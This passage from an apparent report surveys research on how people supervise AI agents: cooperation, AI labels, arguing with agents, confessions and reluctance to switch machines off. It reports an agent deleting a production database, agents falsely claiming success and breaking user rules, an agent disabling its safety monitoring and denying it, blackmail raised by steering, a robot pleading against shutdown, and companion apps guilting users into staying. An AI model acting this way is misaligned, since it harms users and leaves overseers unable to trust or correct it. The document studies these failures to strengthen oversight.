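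How much people cooperate with a model also depends on its character. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, ran a prisoner's dilemma experiment with 1,152 participants, who played ten rounds, each with a new partner, and exchanged messages before choosing. In the main version, participants knew whether their partner was a human or a machine. They cooperated about as often with a "fair" model, which weighed the joint interest against its own and sometimes broke its promises, as they did with humans. They cooperated less with a selfish model and with one designed to be helpful, even though the helpful model reliably kept its word.

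Participants who had agreed to cooperate broke that promise more often with each of the three models than with a human, even with the fair model, which they rated as more trustworthy than their human partners. This fits the lower moral engagement in the meta-analysis.

Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, found more cooperation when people faced the same partner repeatedly. Most of the 234 participants played a prisoner's dilemma over several rounds with GPT-5.2. They cooperated 49% of the time without conversation and 84% of the time when they could chat with the model once before starting. Chatting before every round added less than a percentage point. With chat before every round, participants cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the model than others did with a human, although this difference was no longer significant in the last three games.

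The high cooperation rate may reflect self-interest rather than concern for the model. In the repeated games, GPT-5.2 punished betrayal for longer than humans did, so participants benefited from cooperating. In Wang and colleagues' study, by contrast, participants met a new partner each round and could exploit a helpful model without suffering for it later. An ordinary workplace agent is closer to the helpful model, since it doesn't usually retaliate against its supervisor. That would suggest that people feel fairly free to treat it as they like, which on balance should make it easier for an overseer to interrupt it.

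Participants who played with a human most often copied their partner's previous move, so they responded to a betrayal immediately. Unconditional cooperation was the most common strategy with GPT-5.2, and best described 40% of participants, compared with 15% of those who faced a human. An overseer who routinely forgave an agent's faults would be a poor check on it. But GPT-5.2 rarely betrayed anyone first, so most participants had little to forgive, and Anwar and Georgalos caution that their estimates cannot cleanly separate unconditional from conditional cooperation.

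### Whether an AI label changes behaviour

If people treat machines differently from humans, telling them that they are dealing with a machine should change their behavior. Some early experiments found large effects. In a sales experiment by Luo and colleagues, cited in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026), disclosing that the seller was an AI reduced purchases by more than 79%. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants learned they were dealing with bots.

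Recent experiments on persuasion have found much less difference between responses to AI and to humans. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model wrote it, told others that a human expert did, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages shifted opinions by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no significant difference, although 92% of the people who saw a label believed it.

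In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested AI labels in live conversations (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*). Their chatbot tried to persuade 1,500 UK adults to support a policy. One group saw no label. A second group saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat, and 98% of that group later remembered it. The third group saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

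Opinions moved by 12.6 points without a label, 13.1 points with one, and only 6.3 points among people who had read the chatbot's instructions. This last group argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure made the difference, because participants saw the chatbot's aim, its method and the order to conceal the aim all at once. The effect might also fade as people get used to such disclosures.

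The plain label may have failed because participants already knew they were talking to a chatbot. At least 98% of every group knew this, including those who saw no label. That explanation can't account for what Gallegos and colleagues found, since only 31% of the people who weren't told the author thought an AI had written the message. Their participants may have cared more about the arguments than about who had made them. The messages were factual, and the researchers had corrected the errors.

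Labels have more effect on images. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labeling an AI-generated image reduced belief in its implied claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. People treat a photograph as evidence that something happened, so its origin matters in a way that the origin of an argument may not. However, some evidence suggests that the origin of an argument matters too. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, cites an experiment by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 participants discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell further if they thought they were talking to a human.

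Labels can also weaken an emotional response without removing it. In the experiment by Kleinert et al. on conversations between strangers, participants rated their closeness to their partner on a nine-point scale. After the conversation, closeness averaged 4.17 when the researchers had labelled the partner as human and 3.72 when they had labelled it as an AI. Participants also wrote shorter replies to partners labelled as AI. Their closeness to these partners still rose by about one point over the conversation, not much less than the 1.2 points for partners labelled as human.

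These results are easiest to reconcile if disclosure works only when it tells people something new that is relevant to their decision. An overseer already knows that the agent is an AI, so a banner repeating this would probably not make anyone check its work more carefully, but information about its instructions might. For example, if the clerk learns that the IT manager told the retailer's agent to remove as many duplicates as possible, the clerk has a specific reason to look for customers it merged by mistake. The persuasion experiments did not test this, but it would be easy to try.

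### The duty to disclose in European law

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, though legislators postponed the Act's high-risk duties. It requires providers of chatbots and other AI systems meant for direct contact with people to make sure users learn they are dealing with an AI (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr). Providers must also add machine-readable marks to synthetic text, images, video and audio, while organisations that use AI must disclose deepfakes and emotion recognition (Tridwip, 2026, *EU introduces world’s first AI law*). These organisations must also label AI-generated text for the public if no human has reviewed it or taken editorial control. Fines can reach €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher (John, 2026, *AI, deepfakes and chatbots, transparency obligations will change from 2 August*).

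Article 50 probably does more for affected outsiders than for overseers, because outsiders often don't know that an AI is involved. If the woman who bought the mower asks about her warranty and the retailer's agent answers, she should learn that she is talking to an AI. The labelling rule for public text could also cover a blog post that an agent publishes without human review. But if the retailer's agent deletes the woman's record without interacting with her, the duty to inform users does not seem to apply, and she would need another way to find out why her warranty disappeared.

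People also may not see a website's AI label when an agent contacts them by phone or through someone else's platform. *Disclosure By Design* (Summerfield, 2026) therefore proposes that the models themselves should disclose that they are AI whenever a user asks directly. In tests of deployed systems, how often they did so varied considerably between providers and between text and voice, so someone who asks whether a caller is an AI cannot yet count on a truthful answer.

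## Arguing with agents and scolding them

People who know they are dealing with an AI still argue with it. Much of this is sensible, because agents take their instructions in words. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. In a typical session, people make most of the decisions about what to do, and the agent makes most of those about how to do it. If the garden machinery retailer's agent picks a matching rule the clerk thinks is wrong, the clerk has to object in the chat.

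### Why people argue with software

An agent gives reasons that people can dispute, whereas a spreadsheet that rejects a formula just displays an error code. When a clerk reads "I merged these records because the addresses match", it is natural to reply with a counter-argument. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (Karami, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) sorts the humanlike features of ChatGPT's answers into 17 types, including explaining the reasoning behind an action, announcing a decision and apologising. The paper draws partly on prompts designed to bring out such behaviour, and on older models, so it doesn't show how common each type is today.

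Arguing also often seems to work. AI models tend to validate a user's view more than another person might, as Daniel (2026) reported in *AI affirms our own viewpoints and harms willingness to resolve conflict*. A user who objects to an agent's choice will therefore probably win some arguments they should lose. If the clerk wrongly insists that two records belong to one customer, the agent may agree and delete a real customer's record.

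At other times, objections have no visible effect, so users object again. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 recorded sessions with coding agents. They describe agents that kept asking for confirmation after users had told them not to, or marked tasks as done without the approval users had required, even after repeated complaints. People would probably raise their voices at a colleague who did this.

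People may be more inclined to punish an agent that has a humanlike manner. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* describes an experiment in which participants played a prisoner's dilemma against either a humanlike or a robotic agent. Participants facing the humanlike agent cooperated less as the game went on, while cooperation with the robotic agent stayed steady. The researcher, Scott-Sharoni, had predicted that people would retaliate against a humanlike agent that failed to cooperate. Retaliating in a game is different from scolding, but both make more sense against a person than against a program.

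### When an argument stops being control

An instruction tells the agent something about what to do next. A more precise way to distinguish it from scolding is to imagine that the agent gives exactly the reply the user wants, and ask what would change. If a clerk writes "Those are mother and daughter, so restore the second record", the ideal reply comes with a restored record. "Admit that you ignored what I told you" would get the clerk only an admission, and the customer would still be missing from the database.

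The test also identifies good instructions sent to the wrong place. Suppose the agent has deleted real customers' records in three separate runs, and each time the clerk has told it never to delete any without asking. The agent will probably reply that it will comply, but it still has permission to delete records, so an email to the IT manager would do more than a fourth message in the chat.

Asking the agent why it deleted someone can pass the test too, if the answer names a rule that the clerk then looks up.

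### What the session logs show

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) has the best figures on how often users object. Its data come from almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers agreed to publish. A language model labelled users' messages as corrections, rejections, reports of failure or none of these. In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns, about ten times as often as they interrupted the agent. Users who let the agent write nearly all the code pushed back about as often as those who wrote some of it themselves.

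Most of this is probably ordinary requests for changes rather than anger. "Make the button blue" can count as a correction, and 87.5% of the sessions received a success rating of at least 50 out of 100. The most common kind of user was the "expert nitpicker", Baumann and colleagues' term for someone who sticks to one goal and corrects the output in detail. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, so users who had left something out often had to notice it in the result and then correct it. The developers were early adopters who volunteered their logs, so other users may object more or less often.

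Much less is known about swearing. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally leaked the code of Claude Code, and developers found that it scans messages for profanity, insults and phrases such as "this sucks". According to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, the tool appears to log that the user was negative. Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the code, said that this doesn't change the model's responses and only helps the company see whether frustration rises or falls between releases. The leaked code doesn't show how often users trigger the detector. If Kim is right, Anthropic can use the swearing to track frustration, but the log doesn't record what went wrong.

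It is hard to tell from logs whether an agent's work improves after a user objects. Tang and colleagues used a language model to identify 16,118 episodes in which a user visibly corrected or resisted an agent. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample to be genuine. The conversation showed a fix in only 9.33% of the episodes. The agent made 91.49% of these fixes after the user pushed back and 2.99% unprompted, and in the rest the user took over. Pushback therefore led to a visible fix by the agent in about 8.5% of all episodes.

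That figure almost certainly understates the success rate, because users are more likely to report a failure than to confirm that something now works. In the other 90.67% of episodes, the outcome is unknown. The study counted an episode only if a user had objected, so it would have missed any error an agent fixed before anyone complained. The 91.49% is therefore not evidence that agents rarely repair their own mistakes.

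Objections may do little to improve the next session. After a session with at least one such episode, the next session in the same project also had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without any. Differences in difficulty between projects would produce this pattern even if every correction carried over between sessions. The pattern would also appear if users corrected each fault in the conversation without changing the agent's standing instructions.

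*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) offers more direct evidence that objections contain useful information. The study reran 89 recorded coding sessions with new agents, telling one agent to avoid the actions the original user had objected to and another to repeat them. A language model played the user, working from a description of what the real person had wanted and why they had asked for it.

Each run's score was the share of the user's goals the agent met, multiplied by (*r* + 1)/(*s* + 1), where *r* is the number of messages the real user sent after the opening request and *s* is the number the simulated user sent. For example, if an agent met 80% of the goals after three further messages from the simulated user, and the real user had sent seven, the score would be 0.8 × 8/4 = 1.6. If the simulated user sent more messages than the real user, the multiplier was below 1 and reduced the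 score.

The agent that avoided the unwelcome actions won 66.3% of the comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. It did better on 52 tasks and worse on 23. Kim and colleagues ran this test to check their simulated users, not to measure the value of feedback, and the scoring favors this agent because avoiding a known annoyance should draw fewer complaints. The winning agent also had the objections as instructions before it started work. A clerk can get something similar by having the IT manager add a correction to the standing instructions, so it applies from the first step of the next run.

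### When the agent disagrees

Sometimes an agent should argue back. If a clerk orders it to delete a record that belongs to an open warranty claim, an objection could save the record, but only if the clerk takes it seriously.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested how people respond when a chatbot disagrees with them. According to Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026), they gave each of 482 US adults one of three hypothetical dilemmas, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. Participants made a choice, rated how strongly they believed in it, and then received an AI response that either supported or challenged their reasoning.

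The chatbot's support made participants more confident in their choice, but its challenges did not significantly reduce their confidence. Participants it challenged were more likely to see it as machine-like and less able to understand emotions, and they were less interested in using AI for similar conversations. Atakan Atamer, who co-led the study, concludes that people may simply discount an AI that disagrees with them.

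The dilemmas had no right answer and depended on people's feelings, which gave participants an easy reason to dismiss a machine's opinion. But a clerk and an agent who disagree about a warranty can look up its terms. People also changed their minds considerably in the persuasion experiments on policy questions, although they had not just been defending a personal choice. The Michigan result therefore probably applies best to matters of judgment, such as whether a customer would mind a mistake.

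The effect of agreement is more worrying for oversight, because a clerk who argues until the agent agrees may become more certain of being right, even though the agreement adds no evidence. Since models tend to agree with users, an overseer who wants a second opinion should ask a colleague or check the records.

### An interrogation after a data loss

In the case Mallett reported, the database that Cursor wiped in nine seconds belonged to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, PocketOS was using Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, the agent ran into a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The volume contained the live database and its recent backups. The agent had found an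 access token, which works like a password for programs, and nobody at PocketOS had realised that the token allowed deletions.

The founder, Jer Crane, then asked the agent to explain itself. It listed the safety rules it had violated and wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying. Crane published the story on X as lifeof_jer, under the title *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Despite the title, Crane puts much of the blame on "systemic failures" at the two vendors.

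The questioning did not bring back any data. MITSMR Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that PocketOS's service was disrupted for more than 30 hours. Railway's system had carried out the agent's request without asking for confirmation. Railway recovered the data and added a delay before deletions take effect, according to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. Unlike an apology, the delay protects customers even if an agent makes the same mistake again.

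PocketOS could have limited the damage too. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* traces the failure to the decision to let the agent work on live infrastructure instead of in a test environment. A token with narrower permissions, or a backup the agent couldn't reach, would have made the wrong guess much less harmful.

The confession may still have helped indirectly, because it made a striking headline. According to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), the post drew 4.5 million views, and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped restore the data within an hour of joining the discussion. If that is right, the exchange with the agent was useful as material for a public report, though it is hard to see what it achieved as a correction.

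### Why a confession is weak evidence

When someone asks a language model to explain an earlier action, the model generates new text from the conversation so far, which includes the record of what happened and, usually, an accusation. An apologetic list of broken rules fits that conversation well, whether or not it describes the process that led to the deletion. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) explains that training pushes models to act like a character with humanlike traits, which is why they may apologize for a mistake.

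People can verify parts of the agent's confession, so one reader of lifeof_jer's post on a FreeBSD forum went a little too far in objecting that people might as well claim their tarot deck had confessed. Crane could compare the list of broken rules with the agent's instructions and log. But the agent's statement that it "guessed" is a claim about the cause, and a log can only show that no check took place. The Verge similarly warned readers to be cautious about details that came from the chatbot itself.

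Agents also misreport their work when nobody has accused them of anything. In 22.58% of the episodes Tang and colleagues examined, the agent gave a wrong account of its progress, typically by claiming success too early. Some agents reported that uploads or tests had succeeded when the next message showed they had not. In more than a quarter of these cases, the agent had also broken a rule the user had set. Wrong accounts made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, even as episodes of all kinds became rarer per user message.

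Baumann and colleagues cite a much lower figure from Transluce, an AI research organisation, which found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of the *SWE-chat* sessions. Transluce's figure is a share of all sessions, including those in which nothing went wrong, while Tang and colleagues looked only at episodes in which a user had objected. An overseer can test a claim of success by opening the file or running the program, but cannot test an agent's account of its motives that way.

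In October 2026, OpenAI described an agent that weakened the company's internal safety monitoring during a coding task, then falsely told the user that it had not (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). In this and one other recent incident, the agent considered whether to preserve the safeguards but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. If the company that built the model doesn't know why this happened, a user is unlikely to find out by questioning the agent.

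Overseers should treat an agent's confessions and denials as hints about where to look, and use the logs and settings to determine what happened. A false denial is probably more dangerous than a false confession, because it gives the overseer a reason to stop looking. A false confession at least draws attention to the fault, though it may lead people to repair the wrong thing.

### Apologies and trust

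A person who apologises usually implies that they will try to behave differently, and they look worse if they don't. An agent's apology carries no such commitment unless somebody changes its instructions or permissions. Karami and colleagues class apologies such as "I apologize for the confusion" as social etiquette, along with polite acknowledgments, and overseers would benefit from reading them that way.

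People may readily forgive machines. Gaetano (2021), in *People Dislike Chatbots, But Forgive Them More Often When Something Goes Wrong*, describes two experiments at the University of Göttingen with 200 participants each. Participants imagined they had moved house and had to update their address with their energy provider by online chat. A chatbot answered all of them, but the researchers told only half that it was not human. As the title indicates, people disliked the chatbot but were more forgiving when it failed.

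This comparison shows how people judge a machine's failure but doesn't show what an apology adds. Forgiveness is also different from trust. A customer may forgive a chatbot's mistake and still ask for a human next time. If nothing else had changed, restoring an overseer's trust would even be a problem. Suppose the retailer's agent apologises for deleting the daughter's record, and the clerk goes back to approving its plans after a quick glance. The matching rule is still wrong, and the agent now has a less attentive overseer. The clerk should stay suspicious until the IT manager confirms that someone has changed the rule.

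### Whether hostile language changes what an agent does

Some people advise users to be nice to agents for practical reasons. IBTimes UK's *'You Should Be Nice to AI'* (2026) reports a suggestion by Erin Griffith, a *New York Times* technology reporter, that politeness could get better results from them. According to the headline, rude treatment could make agents "panic", but the article notes that there is no convincing evidence that AI systems experience emotional distress. Hostile language could still affect an agent's conduct without causing distress.

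*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how this might happen. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, had the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing 171 emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate", with 1,200 stories for each. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion, and subtracted the average across emotions. The result was an "emotion vector" for each emotion, a pattern of activity associated with it. They could measure how active the pattern was in other conversations, or strengthen it artificially, which is known as steering.

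The emotion vectors responded to the meaning of users' messages. Their activity changed when the researchers varied only the dose in a message about taking a painkiller, from safe to dangerous. Steering with the vectors also changed the model's preferences. The researchers had the model choose between pairs of activities and rated each activity on the Elo scale used in chess. Strengthening the "hostile" vector while the model read about an activity lowered that activity's rating by 303 points on average, while strengthening "blissful" raised it by 212.

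Steering also changed how often the model misbehaved, for example by cheating on tasks or attempting blackmail. The Decoder reports that strengthening "desperate" made blackmail more frequent and strengthening "calm" made it less frequent. A moderate increase in "angry" also led to more blackmail, but with a large increase, the model revealed the secret, an affair, to the whole company instead of using it as leverage.

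These experiments don't show that a rude user makes an agent misbehave, because the researchers changed the model's internal activity directly and an insult might not produce the same change. An insult could activate patterns for anger, guilt or fear, which might affect conduct differently. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the patterns reflect whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text and are not by themselves a lasting record of anyone's mood. The researchers stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything.

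*Under Pressure* (2026) tests something closer to what an impatient user does. Small language models received a programming task with a constraint they could not honestly satisfy in general, followed by one of eight messages in different emotional tones. The study reports measurable shifts in behaviour, but the messages differed in more than tone. The calm message asked for the most truthful answer. The "pressure" message said that a narrow shortcut was acceptable if it passed the visible checks, so a model that took the shortcut may simply have been doing what the message allowed.

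Real users can make the same mistake. A clerk who writes "I don't care how you do it, just get rid of the duplicates by five" is expressing annoyance, but also seems to lift every restriction on the agent. In OpenAI's two incidents, agents read permission into much more ordinary instructions. So overseers should probably worry more about what an angry message permits than about how rude it is.

Hostility can still spoil a conversation. MIT News quotes the researcher Pat Pataranutaporn describing a feedback loop in which people who believe an AI is manipulative become more negative toward it, and the AI becomes more negative in return. This may make the next correction harder to communicate, even if the agent does nothing worse than match the user's negative tone.

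### Correcting an agent without stopping or reporting it

Arguing with an agent is most useful for correcting misunderstandings about what the user wants, which the agent often has no other way to discover. It is a poor substitute for stopping an agent that is doing damage. The PocketOS deletion was over before anyone could have typed an objection. When an agent may be about to do something irreversible, the overseer should stop it first and discuss it afterwards.

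Arguing with an agent may also replace reporting it. A clerk who has scolded the agent, received an apology and got the record back could easily feel that the matter is closed. This is a guess, because the studies described here didn't measure whether people who argue with an agent report it less often. People can do both. Crane questioned the agent and then told the public, and the matplotlib maintainers replied to an agent where anyone could read the exchange.

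Someone busy correcting one agent may not consider whether another would need less correction. Kim and colleagues showed 16 users of coding agents simulated replays of their own sessions with three different agents. After reading them, 14 changed how they ranked the agents, and 10 of these changed their first choice. The replays can't prove that the new rankings were better, but they helped users decide whether to replace an agent in a way that no single argument with it could.

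The retailer could limit arguing by having the clerk correct a fault in the chat once and, if it comes back, send the transcript to the IT manager. Even when the exchange is bad-tempered, the transcript shows what the clerk asked for and what the agent did, so the clerk only needs to forward it.

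## Politeness, deference and reluctance to switch a machine off

People are also polite and deferential to machines. They say "please" to a chatbot, follow a robot's directions, or leave a device running at its request. Deferring to an agent can be worse for oversight than arguing with it, because someone who argues has at least noticed a fault.

### Habit, sympathy and fear

Suppose a clerk at a garden machinery retailer sees an AI agent deleting the wrong customer records, but takes half a minute to press stop. The clerk may let the agent finish its message out of habit, because people learn as children not to interrupt. The clerk may feel sympathy for something that has been helpful all morning, or may fear the consequences, such as a half-merged database, an annoyed manager or, less plausibly, an agent that bears a grudge.

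Different motives for hesitating to switch a machine off need different remedies. If the hesitation is a habit, a rule to stop first and ask later would probably be enough to break it. A clerk who worries that stopping the machine will leave a database half-merged has a practical concern that would apply to any software, and needs a backup and a manager who tolerates false alarms.

Many people are polite to AI, though the figures depend on the question. In June and July 2025, YouGov polled more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries, and 43% regularly said "please" or "thank you" to AI tools. Americans were among the least polite, according to KTVZ's *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds*. When Talker Research polled 2,000 US office workers who use AI, 86% said they used these words with it, and 27% did so every time. The 86% probably includes people who are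 only occasionally polite. TripleTen, which sells technology courses, paid for that poll. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* reports a survey by TechRadar's publisher in which 67% of American and 71% of British AI users were polite.

Some of this politeness is deliberate. One office worker in the Talker Research poll thought that AI responds better to "please", even if the prompt is weak. Another didn't want to get used to being rude. In another Talker Research poll, 39% of Americans thought that people's past behaviour toward AI would one day be taken into account somehow. This is the closest these surveys come to measuring fear, but people who believe this may still say "thank you" for another reason. Surveys are also bad at detecting habit, because people who act without thinking may have no reason to report.

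Politeness doesn't necessarily weaken oversight. "Please stop now" is as clear as "stop", and the matplotlib maintainer replied courteously to the agent that had attacked him. Politeness becomes a problem when it delays or replaces a decision, and surveys about whether people say "please" to AI don't measure that.

### A robot that asks to stay on

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested whether people would leave a robot on if it objected to being switched off. Their 85 participants were nearly all students, with an average age of just under 23. Each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. An experimenter in another room secretly controlled the robot. It joked and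 talked about itself with some participants and kept strictly to the task with the others.

The experimenter then announced over a loudspeaker that saving the data would take a while, and added, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." The robot begged 43 participants not to, saying it was scared that it would stay dark, and said nothing to the other 42.

Thirteen of the 43 people (30%) who heard the robot object to being switched off left it on, compared with one of the 42 (2%) who heard no objection. Those who switched it off hesitated for an average of 10.0 seconds after an objection and 4.7 seconds without one.

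Most of the extra hesitation came from people whose robot had been businesslike. After its plea, they took 14.4 seconds on average to switch it off, compared with 6.2 seconds for those who had chatted with a sociable robot. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the sudden show of emotion contradicted people's impression of a businesslike machine, so they needed time to make sense of it. However, times in the businesslike group varied so much that a few very slow people may explain much of the difference. The robot's earlier manner had no significant effect on whether people left it on. According to The Register's *Uptight robots that suddenly beg to stay alive* (2018), more than a third of the 22 people who heard the businesslike robot's plea left it on.

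The 14 people who left the robot on could give more than one reason. The most common, given by eight, was that they felt sorry for it because it had said it was afraid. Six didn't want to act against its will, and three pointed out that they had been free to choose. Two wondered whether it would continue the conversation, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised.

Some of the difficulty was practical rather than emotional. Of the 71 people who tried to switch the robot off, 35 needed more than one attempt and 11 needed the experimenter's help, although everyone had received an explanation of the button. A company whose staff are slow to stop an agent should check that they know how before looking for a psychological cause.

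### Permission and orders

The wording of the announcement probably mattered. Horstmann and colleagues asked participants whether they had understood it as a request or a free choice, and the average answer was almost exactly midway between the two.

*Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) describes an earlier experiment in which people played the puzzle game Mastermind for eight minutes with iCat, a small robot with a movable face. Participants read in the instructions beforehand that they would have to switch the robot off after the game, and that this would erase its memory and personality forever. When participants were told to switch it off, the robot begged every one of them to leave it on. Its speech slowed as they turned the dial.

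All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. They took 34.5 seconds on average if it had been agreeable and had made intelligent suggestions, and 11.8 seconds if neither was true. The first group had only eight people and the second 11, so these times are very uncertain, and Bartneck and colleagues urge great care with them. The experiment also had no silent robot for comparison, so it can't show how much the begging contributed to the delay.

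The two experiments used different robots, tasks and participants, but their results suggest that a clear order stops people from refusing, even if they still hesitate. Consistent with this, Horstmann and colleagues describe a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience study with a robot as the victim. Participants felt compassion for the robot, but all of them followed the experimenter's instructions up to the highest shock.

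That would be useful for oversight if it holds for AI agents. The retailer could tell the clerk in writing to stop the agent whenever it deletes a record that isn't in the approved plan. The clerk would then be following an instruction instead of making a personal decision about a helpful machine.

Orders to switch a robot off may not work equally well on everyone. Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, found that when a robot's request conflicted with a person's instruction, participants with positive attitudes toward robots were more likely to grant its request not to be switched off, and those with negative attitudes were more likely to switch it off. Horstmann and colleagues similarly found that a robot's objection made no noticeable difference to how long people with very negative attitudes hesitated. Someone very enthusiastic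 about AI may therefore be a poor choice to have sole responsibility for stopping an agent, though someone who dislikes the agent might stop it too often.

Some people react to switching a machine off even when it doesn't object. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) had 40 students sort screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm appeared to watch, then switch the arm off. When its motors all cut out at once, as they normally would, most students described the arm as if it had died. When it slowly folded up first, most said it had gone to sleep. The arm had greeted the students with a nod and leaned in to follow their work, so it was livelier than ordinary factory equipment. The descriptions don't show whether the students would hesitate to switch it off again.

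*Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024) reports an experiment in which people compared pairs of AIs with different features. A humanlike body and abilities such as expressing emotion and cooperating were among the features that most increased their moral concern. A text agent has no body, but it can easily express emotion. The paper also cites a study of the companion chatbot Replika, in which users felt guilty about causing its "death" when they deleted the app. This is the closest parallel to the robot experiments for a text-based system. However, these users had a personal relationship with the chatbot, and guilt didn't necessarily stop them from deleting it.

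### Following a robot through smoke

People can also defer to a machine's judgment without feeling sorry for it. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), participants first watched a guide robot perform an ordinary task, sometimes badly. They then had to decide whether to follow it during a fire simulated with artificial smoke and alarms.

All the participants followed the robot in a simulated emergency, regardless of how well it had performed before, according to CBS News. The researchers believed that participants saw the robot as an authority figure, especially under stress. In simulations without an emergency, people were less likely to trust a robot that had made mistakes.

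The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists several other reasons the researchers considered for why participants followed the robot. Participants may have known they weren't in danger, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. They may have trusted technology because they were young, or followed the robot to be polite.

Most of the effect is probably automation bias. Participants who had seen the robot fail followed it anyway, as people do with a satnav. The researchers could get people to stop following only by having the robot make errors during the emergency itself. This suggests that participants were judging the robot's competence, since courtesy alone would give them no reason to stop. But some kept following even then, in some cases toward a dark room blocked by furniture. To find out how much deference contributed,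 researchers would need to compare the robot with an illuminated arrow that had made the same mistakes. If people followed both equally often, the robot's social qualities would have made little difference.

Explanations seem to make people follow robots even more readily. In Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues' *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2020), participants in a simulated building could follow either a guide robot or a crowd of animated people going a different way. They were more likely to follow the robot if it explained its directions. AI agents explain themselves constantly, so a hurried clerk may accept an agent's plausible reason for deleting a record without looking at the record.

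### Chatbots that answer a goodbye

Some companion apps take advantage of users' manners when users try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model hold short chats with six popular apps and then say goodbye, 200 times for each app. They classed a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty for leaving or hinted at something the user would miss.

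In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies were manipulative, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none, and including it would lower the average to about 31%. The manipulative replies came after only four exchanges, so users didn't need to build a relationship with the app first.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies make people stay longer. They had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion the researchers had built, send it a goodbye, and leave whenever they liked. Participants stayed for another 16 seconds on average after a neutral reply, compared with 42 seconds if the companion claimed that it existed only for them and needed them, and 98 seconds if it said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left.

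Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the increase. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger led people to send extra messages, often to tell the companion off. De Freitas and colleagues had expected little guilt, because one short chat gives people little reason to feel responsible for a chatbot. In Horstmann's experiment, by contrast, most of those who gave in felt sorry for the robot. Pity may be stronger when a machine has a body and says it is afraid, or people may mention it more readily when asked to explain a decision in their own words.

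Politeness was still common. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants wrote again after a manipulative reply. About 43% of these participants answered politely, and 75% repeated that they were leaving. One participant, after the companion pretended to grab them by the arm, suggested talking again after 8 p.m. The sample leaves out everyone who left without replying, so it overstates how polite people are in general. Politeness mostly seems to have delayed people a little without changing their minds.

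The "one more thing" reply was the most effective message and also among the least resented. In a separate experiment with 1,137 people, needy and coercive replies made participants more inclined to abandon the app and warn others about it, while the "one more thing" reply did neither. People are unlikely to report a tactic that delays them if it doesn't annoy them.

A workplace agent could have a similar effect even if nobody designed it to. If a clerk types "stop" and the agent replies that it has just found something odd in the warranty records, the clerk may well want to hear about it. A stop button outside the chat avoids this because it halts the agent before it can reply, and the clerk can read about the records afterwards.

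### Users who hand over their judgment

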